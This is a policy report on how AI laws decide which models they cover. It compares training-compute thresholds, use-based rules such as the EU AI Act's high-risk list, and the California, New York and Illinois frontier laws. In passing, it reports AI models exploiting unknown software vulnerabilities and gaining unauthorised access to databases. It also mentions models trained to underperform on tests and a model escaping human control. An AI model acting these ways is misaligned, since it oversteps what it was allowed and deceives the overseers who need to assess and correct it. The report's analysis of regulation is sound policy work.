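# Regulating AI Models by Training Compute, by Application, or by Both

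## How a law decides which AI models it covers

Any law or government order that places duties on the people who build, sell or use AI needs a rule of scope, a test for which AI it covers. The term "AI" is too broad to serve as that test because it includes programs that play games, write text, predict the shapes of proteins and diagnose eye disease. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argued that things with such different risks need different treatment. He advised legislators to name what causes the risk: how engineers made the system, what people use it for, or what it can do.

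Legislators have mostly used three ways to decide which AI models a law covers. A compute threshold covers any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation, whatever people later use it for. Application-based classification covers AI by its purpose or setting, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, however small the model. A hybrid regime makes coverage depend on both training compute and a field, purpose or type of data. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the US think tank AEI.

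### Models, systems and applications

A model is the core of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A system is the model plus whatever people need to use it, though there is no agreed border between the two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) counts the weights and source code as the model, and everything else, such as the interface and any calls to other models, as part of the system. An application is the use of a system for a particular job in a particular setting.

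Suppose company A trains a language model that can summarise, translate and write code. This is a general-purpose model, meaning that it can do a wide range of distinct tasks and other firms can build it into many products. Company B connects to the model over the internet, adds instructions, a database and a user interface, and sells the result as a tool for ranking job applicants. A retailer buys the tool and uses it to hire shop staff. Company A made the model, company B made the system, and the retailer's hiring is the application.

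US laws usually call A the developer. The AI Act uses different terms, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, so A and B are both providers. The retailer is a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. One company can hold all these roles at once, as the big AI laboratories often do.

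The roles matter because each party knows different things. A can work out its training compute before training starts but has little idea what B's customers will do. The retailer knows exactly how it is using the tool but probably knows nothing about training compute. So a compute threshold naturally puts duties on A, and an application-based rule puts them on B and the retailer. The AI Act ties the second kind of rule to "intended purpose", the use a provider states for its system in its instructions and marketing. B's sales brochure is enough to make its product a hiring tool, while A's model barely has an intended purpose.

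Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and get some of their ability from that software and from the computing power used to run them. A rule about single models does not account for these other sources of ability.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where raising the exponent by one means ten times as much compute.

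A FLOP count is a total number of operations, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, give the threshold in one Californian bill as operations per second. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. About a thousand of these chips would take a year at the same speed to reach 10^25 FLOP.

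The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total. A developer can start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. Or it can start from the model, with a formula that is standard for language models:

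C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula C ≈ 6ND estimates training compute, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

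The formula fits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design and use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, as it does in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example, because it is dense and Meta published the figures. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) the company reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

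C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25. On compute alone, that puts the model above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act but below the 10^26 threshold in California's law and in US Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025.

The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent in these estimates, which would not move Llama 3.1 405B across either line. For small models, the choice of method can matter much more. The Commission also uses a lower line, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and it lists eight models of very roughly a billion parameters to justify the figure. For one of them, with one billion parameters, it started from 370,000 hours of chip time, assumed that the chips ran at half their peak speed, and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission does not name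 this model, but its size and chip hours match the ones Meta published for Llama 3.2 1B. *UberWeb* applies the 6ND formula to Llama 3.2 1B and gets 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a twelfth of the Commission's figure and below the 10^23 line. To reach the Commission's figure by 6ND, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens, and the largest dataset in the Commission's list has 36 trillion. Either the chips ran far below half speed or many of the hours went on work that the formula leaves out.

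### Who is covered, and what they must do

A law must specify whom it covers (classification) and what they must do (obligation). Heim and Koessler split the legislator's task into five questions, of which only the last is about obligation: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric to identify those models by, what threshold to set, and what to require of models above it.

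Two rules can use the same compute threshold but impose very different duties, which is easy to miss because public argument tends to focus on the number. Under the 2023 executive order, the developer of a model above 10^26 training operations had to report to the federal government on its training plans, security and safety tests. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, also used 10^26. It would have required safety plans and reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued for damages. A company could therefore consistently accept the threshold in the order and oppose it in the bill.

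The choice of metric affects which duties a law should impose. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is that a crude metric should trigger only light, reversible duties, while more burdensome duties should require a better metric. Wrongly making a harmless model's developer fill in a form does little harm compared with wrongly blocking the model's release.

### Proxies and their two errors

Legislators care about risk, which the AI Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Nobody can measure a model's risk directly, so laws rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for risk. Proxies are common in lawmaking. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, using the user count as a proxy for the damage a platform could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds,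 don't object to proxies in general, but they think training compute is a bad one.

Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy". Purpose is a proxy too. A regulator who knows that a tool ranks job applicants knows that its mistakes would hurt people, but not whether it makes any.

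Every proxy therefore covers some models that pose little risk (over-inclusion) and misses some that pose a lot (under-inclusion). The table below applies two imaginary laws to five invented models. One covers every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the other covers any AI used in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis.

| Invented model | Training compute (FLOP) | Use | Serious risk? | Compute law | Use law |
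|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chat model that can plan cyberattacks | 6 × 10^25 | Any | Yes | Catches it | Misses it (under-inclusion) |
| Weather model | 2 × 10^25 | Forecasting | No | Catches it (over-inclusion) | Leaves it out |
| CV ranker that marks women down | 10^20 | Hiring | Yes | Misses it (under-inclusion) | Catches it |
| Scheduler that books interview rooms | 10^19 | Hiring | No | Leaves it out | Catches it (over-inclusion) |
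| Small, efficient model that can plan cyberattacks | 4 × 10^24 | Any | Yes | Misses it (under-inclusion) | Misses it (under-inclusion) |

Combining the two tests doesn't eliminate the errors. A law that covered models meeting either test would cover four of the five in the table, two of them needlessly, and would still miss the small attack-planning model. A law that required both would cover none of them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the same effect in successive drafts of SB 1047, where an alternative capability test widened the bill's coverage and a later condition on training cost narrowed it.

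Moving the compute threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering it to 10^24 FLOP would catch the small attack-planning model, but it would also cover many harmless models that aren't in the table. Legislators can avoid some errors by adding conditions. The AI Act's compute thresholds, for example, apply only to general-purpose models, and the European Commission cites a weather model as one that is out of scope however much compute was used to train it. Legislators still need a proxy because no one can reliably fill in the table's fourth column for real models.

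The errors also change over time. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon passed the threshold, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became useless. A compute threshold can start to miss dangerous models as algorithmic efficiency rises, because the same amount of training compute then yields more capability. It can also start to cover unremarkable models from smaller firms as chips get cheaper.

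A law can make a proxy such as training compute less rigid by using a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the developer shows that it is wrong. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is among the most capable, but the provider can try to rebut this with evidence such as test results. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. A rebuttable presumption helps only with over-inclusion, because developers of models below the threshold have little reason to argue that the law should cover them. To cover those models, the regulator needs a separate power to designate them, which the AI Act gives the Commission.

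### Capability tests and developer size

Two other triggers appear in laws and proposals. One is a capability threshold, which covers models based on what they can do in tests. Capability is more closely related to risk than compute is, and the threshold doesn't become outdated when better training methods let models reach the same capabilities with less compute. But capabilities are hard to measure well, and usually no one can measure them until training is over, which is too late for a law meant to govern the training itself.

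Laws that consider a developer's size usually consider training compute too. California's current law, SB 53, defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The AI company Anthropic proposed something similar for federal law in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the proposal would cover a developer of very large models only if it has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion.

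Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies based on size alone, measured, for example, by yearly spending on AI research. Their main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI whichever model it released, but it would miss a small laboratory that built something dangerous on a modest budget.

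## The case for classifying models by training compute

The two fullest defences of compute thresholds are Heim and Koessler's paper and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), a law journal article written mostly by staff of the Institute for Law & AI. Heim co-wrote both, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent opinions. Both argue that governments need a cheap, early test to decide which few of the many new general-purpose models deserve a closer look, and that compute is the best such test for now, though neither claims that it measures danger well.

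### What compute offers a regulator

The most important property, and the most disputed, is that capability tends to increase with compute. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate a model's training compute to its prediction error. Heim and Koessler give two reasons why more capable models are riskier: people can misuse them for more things, and more people rely on them, so a failure does more damage. Better models also make fewer mistakes, which weakens the second reason, and Heim and Koessler admit that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

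Scaling laws predict average error much better than they predict particular skills. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, since a test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting closer. Pistillo and colleagues reply that exactness is often what matters. If the jumps are real in that practical sense, regulators have good reason to look hardest at models trained with more compute than any before them. But they also make it hard to set a threshold just below the point where a particular dangerous skill appears.

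Another advantage of a compute-based law is that developers can work out whether it will apply before they start training, since a frontier run can need tens of thousands of chips and is budgeted well ahead. This matters most for security. Thieves might copy a model's weights during training, so the developer needs protections in place before the model's capabilities can be tested in finished form, and before its users can be counted after release.

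Compute is also a single number that a developer can calculate from its plans or its hardware records. Pistillo and colleagues concede that the industry has no standard for measuring and reporting it. Heim and Koessler think the exact method hardly matters, because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a twofold error equals only six months of growth. Their argument is reasonable for a threshold at the frontier, where a developer soon passes the line by a wide margin, but less convincing for low thresholds. The two estimates for Llama 3.2 1B differ by a factor of twelve, which equals nearly two years of growth.

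Outsiders can, in principle, check how much compute a developer used to train a model. Cloud companies already bill by chip-hours, so they could confirm a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or training data. To confirm a capability claim, a regulator might have to rerun the tests itself. However, routine checks by cloud companies are only a proposal so far, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider that could confirm its figure. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, argues that large-scale cheating is unlikely anyway, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.

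A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will, with the same methods, produce a worse model. Benchmarks are easier to game, because a developer can pick flattering tests or train a model to underperform on them. Pistillo and colleagues list some ways around a compute threshold, though. A developer might train several models that each stay below it and combine their outputs, outsource part of the work, or use data centres in a country with looser rules. Heim and Koessler distinguish evasion from natural progress in the field, such as better algorithms, but both can leave the regulator with a capable model below the threshold.

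Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers without regulators having to define "small". Heim and Koessler put the chip cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call optimistic, and left out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. A fixed threshold protects small developers less as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost less than $10 million after six years.

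*Transformer* argues that without a threshold, regulators who wanted to find dangerous capabilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that almost certainly pose no risk, and only the largest companies could afford to comply. This is a good argument against testing every model, but it doesn't show that compute is a better filter than the developer's total research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer and which would also exempt most small firms.

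### A filter first, then tests

Heim and Koessler would use compute only to decide which models get scrutiny. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold would have to notify the government, test the model's capabilities and assess its risks. The regulator would then compare the results with capability thresholds to determine which safeguards the developer needs. A model can therefore cross the compute threshold without its developer having to do much more than notification, testing and risk assessment.

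They allow a few safeguards in the first stage, such as protecting the weights from theft, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. They also make an exception for thresholds so high that only a handful of rich companies exceed them. Heim has proposed, for example, that cloud providers above a certain compute threshold should have to verify their customers' identities.

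Their five questions for legislators show where this scheme applies. In their sample answers, the risk is large-scale harm to society, the models that could pose it are advanced general-purpose ones, the metric is training compute, the threshold is 10^26 operations, and the requirements are reporting, testing and risk assessment. If the risk were unfair hiring instead, the models of concern would include very small ones, and training compute would no longer be a sensible metric. A legislator who starts by choosing a compute threshold can miss that the right metric depends on the risk.

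A compute threshold can be set above, at, or below the frontier, which in mid-2024 lay between about 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold above the frontier covers only models more powerful than any yet built. The 2023 order set its general threshold there, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. A threshold at the frontier, such as the EU's, also covers the best current models. A threshold below the frontier gives a margin of safety but puts duties on many developers whose models will probably prove harmless. Heim and Koessler recommend higher thresholds for stricter duties.

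A legislature will need to revise whatever threshold it sets. Rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it. But cheaper chips will already bring more small organisations under the rules, and a lower threshold would add many more, so the burden on them is a reason to raise it. Favourable test results would be another. *Transformer* suggests setting the threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount expected for GPT-5, testing every model above it, and raising it if none proves dangerous.

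One proposed way to avoid constant revision is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for algorithmic efficiency much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might refer to 10^25 operations at 2023 levels of efficiency. The adjustment is hard to measure because researchers haven't agreed on which test of performance to use. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, though they think companies can use it internally.

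### Two analogies, tested

Heim and Koessler point out that other areas of law already use thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million users to assess the systemic risks they create. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and does a fuller study only if it does.

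Both analogies fit the procedure, in which an easily obtained number triggers an investigation that determines what happens next. They fit less well with what the number measures. A platform's user count directly measures how many people it could affect, and a contaminant's concentration measures the harmful substance itself, but training compute measures an input to a model that might turn out to be dangerous.

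The contamination analogy has two further problems. First, a given concentration of lead in soil will be just as poisonous in five years, whereas a given amount of compute will probably produce a more capable model by then. Second, an environmental screen is useful because officials can safely ignore a site that passes it, which requires a low threshold. Legislators have often set compute thresholds high, partly to spare small developers, so falling below one is weaker evidence of safety, particularly as algorithms improve. The user-count analogy is closer, since the EU's user threshold is also meant to identify the largest companies, not to show that the rest are harmless.

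### Three state laws with the same threshold

California, New York and Illinois all have laws that use a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 came first and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act also required that the training compute cost more than $100 million, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopted California's definition. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

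SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. This excludes specialised models, however large. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, which is possible because developers know their compute in advance.

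All three laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only the first large run, known as pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total, and that developers would otherwise have to recalculate after every small change. They preferred to allow for later improvements by setting a lower threshold. The choice of method can determine whether a law applies. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would be over the threshold in all three states, but the pre-training run alone would be under it.

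Each law then divides developers into two tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack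 or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

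The main differences between the states are in timing and outside scrutiny:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents (all frontier developers) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Safety framework (large developers) | From the start | From the start | From 1 January 2028 |
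| Disclosure statement to the state (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly independent audit (large developers) | None | None | From 1 January 2028 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states cut the deadline to 24 hours. The closest requirement to a licence is the disclosure statement, without which a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires only details such as ownership, addresses and contacts, plus a share of the regulator's costs. The audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* go further, since the auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the company has complied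 with the law's transparency rules and has good internal controls, but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers and are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have duties but don't face those fines. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, so a company couldn't avoid them by moving a data centre elsewhere.

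The laws follow much of Heim and Koessler's scheme. Crossing the threshold mostly leads to reporting, and the second stage is the safety framework, which must define the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and describe the safeguards. The important difference is that the developer, not a regulator, chooses those capability thresholds. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions in its law every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must favour definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify, three properties that supporters claim for compute. It can only make recommendations to the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold itself.

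### What supporters concede

Heim and Koessler think that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. Bias in hiring, education and public services comes largely from how people use a model, so rules should target those uses. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with any general-purpose model, so rules on these should cover all such models. Ordinary liability and criminal law should apply regardless of compute. Supporters are also unsure whether thresholds suit specialised fields such as biology, where small models may be dangerous.

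Even for large-scale harm, they accept that capability is only part of the risk. The rest depends on how many people want to do harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes. California's legislature made a similar concession in the findings of SB 53, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law.

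Supporters have also had to account for improvements made after pre-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited estimates that these could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The following year Pistillo and colleagues put the range at 5 to 30 times and suggested lowering the threshold as a buffer. They still called compute thresholds one of the best options, but wanted any law that uses one to include a way to update it. Heim and Koessler had expected compute to weaken as a proxy only gradually, but *Transformer* already conceded in 2024 that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 might fall below a threshold. It suggested also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model. The state laws count compute used for reinforcement learning but not for running the model.

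The state thresholds have some industry support. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring's summary on Mondaq. The endorsement is evidence that a very large company can tolerate the duties, but not that compute is the right metric, since almost any rule aimed at frontier developers would cover OpenAI.

Even California still has to decide which companies its policy should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The report also says that models have since found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *Transformer* had defended thresholds as a way to catch such abilities when they first appear, which it expected to happen in the models trained with the most compute. It left open whether regulators should later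 lower the threshold to cover smaller models that gain those abilities, or raise it to keep pace with the frontier.

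## The case for classifying AI by its application

Supporters of application-based classification think the law should regulate AI according to how people use it, since the same model can be harmless in one job and harmful in another. They therefore see little point in arguing about where to set a compute threshold. Newsom (2024), the governor of California, used this argument when he vetoed SB 1047. He described the debate as being about whether to set a threshold based on cost and computation or to evaluate a system's actual risks.

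He complained that the bill ignored whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions", as long as a large system performs them. On this view, a very large model that only summarised meetings would face the same rules as one that helped run a power grid. He also warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so a law about the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

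The warning about small models is a good argument against compute thresholds, but it doesn't favour a list of uses, which would also miss a small model repurposed for a cyberattack. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the National Law Review, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and mostly requires transparency, so he seems to have objected more to what SB 1047 required of large developers than to how it identified them.

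### Why harm depends on context

The fullest defence of classifying AI by its application is *AI safety is not a model property*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it and where.

Their main example is phishing, in which a scammer's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They make the same argument about bioweapons, because most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary synthetic biology. They also argue that a model that never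 wrote a falsehood would still help a propagandist, citing social media research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be placed where attacks arrive, as email scanners and lists of malicious websites are. They think policymakers chose the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily". They allow exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and they think their argument is weaker for bias and accidents. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting. The two sides therefore differ mainly on how many exceptions there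 are.

That number has probably grown. The phishing example works because the model performs one innocent-looking step and a person does the rest. A model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, as some described in the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 have done, has access to much more of the context. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated such attacks and wanted outside experts to test leading models to give defenders early warning. But someone must then decide which models to test, and Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold for that.

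The argument also supports a legal list of uses less strongly than its place in the debate suggests, because scammers will not declare phishing as an intended purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves propose legally requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, a duty that depends on neither training compute nor a list of applications.

### Existing law and existing regulators

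Some technology investors make the same argument. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault (2025) argued from the history of computers. No single law governs how companies build them, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. In a guide to AI liability, a16z wrote, "Regulating development is a bank shot; regulating harm aims straight at the target." To reduce fraud, the firm argues, governments should prosecute fraudsters rather than make everyone who builds a general tool assess whether somebody might commit fraud with it. The firm also argues that audits and impact assessments hurt start-ups more than their richer rivals. It invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

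Regulating use can mean punishing harmful uses or requiring companies to take precautions before anything goes wrong. In its roadmap for federal legislation, a16z favors punishing harmful uses under existing criminal, civil-rights and consumer law. The EU's rules for high-risk uses require extensive work in advance, including the kind of assessment a16z opposes. The historical argument supports a16z's approach for computers, but makers of cars, aircraft and medicines have long had to meet safety rules before selling their products.

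Classifying AI by its application also makes use of sector regulators' expertise. A financial supervisor already knows how lending decisions go wrong, and a medical regulator knows how to test a diagnostic device. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, recommends working out how AI fits into existing law and developing technical standards through bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The EU has moved some way in this direction. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, exempts AI in machinery from most of the Act's high-risk rules and leaves it to the existing machinery regulation. The Commission must add matching safety requirements to that regulation by August 2028.

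A list of uses also holds up better over time than a compute threshold. Hyperdimensional points out that compute is a cost, which developers try to cut even without a legal reason to. US banking law, in contrast, sorts banks by their capital, and firms generally want to grow. A compute threshold therefore relies on a quantity that the whole industry is trying to reduce for any given result, whereas a tenant-screening tool would stay in the same category of use even if its training cost a tenth as much next year.

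But a list of uses can become outdated when people find new ones. Within two years of the AI Act's entry into force, the EU had to add a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it without new legislation, but only within the areas the Act already names.

### How the EU AI Act classifies a high-risk system

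The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk without regard to compute, although its separate rules for general-purpose models involve compute thresholds. A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires a third-party assessment of that product. Article 6(2) covers systems for the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how providers should apply both. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

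For Annex III, a provider has to work through four steps.

1. It identifies the system's intended purpose from everything it has written about the system, including instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. It must do this before putting the system on the market.
2. It compares that purpose with Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a closed list of uses, so a system can operate in one of these areas without being high-risk.
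3. It checks whether Article 6(3) exempts the system.
4. If there is no exemption, the duties for high-risk systems apply.

The Article 6(3) exemption is for systems that don't materially influence decisions. A system qualifies if the provider intends it for any one of four limited roles:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
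- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their health or performance at work. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but it must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission notes that there is no separate test of whether the system is dangerous, so even with the exemption, the Act still uses purpose as a proxy for danger.

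### A job-ranking tool under the Act

In the first section's example, company B sells a retailer a tool for ranking job applicants. B's sales brochure establishes the tool's intended purpose. Annex III lists recruitment and selection, including analyzing applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers the tool.

The European Commission uses almost exactly this case as an example of a tool it classifies as high-risk. Its imaginary tool compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data, scores the candidates and produces a "top 5". Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but they start from it, and it might rank women or people with disabilities lower.

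None of the four exemptions would help B. Ranking involves a judgement about each applicant, so it is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and it comes before the human decision. The tool also profiles people, which alone rules out an exemption. Requiring a recruiter to approve every result wouldn't change the classification. Splitting the tool into modules that each look harmless wouldn't change it either, because the Commission would assess them together.

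Small differences in function can determine whether a program is high-risk. The Commission considers a program exempt if it writes a job advert from skills a recruiter has chosen, but high-risk if it chooses the required skills itself. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format may also be exempt. The scheduler that books interview rooms, which a cruder use-based law would cover, probably falls outside the high-risk category too. The exemption thus removes some over-inclusion but requires many fine distinctions.

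As the provider, B would have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, give the retailer clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and meet requirements for accuracy and security. B could assess its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessors. The retailer, as the deployer, would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, and tell applicants about its use.

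None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said the main reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. The delay comes from the preparation the duties need, and doesn't show that the list of uses is wrong.

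Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If B started selling its tool in November 2027 and made no significant changes to its design, the retailer could keep using it without either company taking on the high-risk duties. The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. So there is no record yet of how well providers classify their own systems, or how often they claim the exemption.

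### Colorado's two laws

Colorado enacted the first broad US law of this kind, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Systems counted as high-risk if they made or influenced consequential decisions about people in fields such as employment, housing, credit, insurance and education. The law would also have required risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments, which Holland & Knight, in an alert on Mondaq, counts among its most burdensome provisions.

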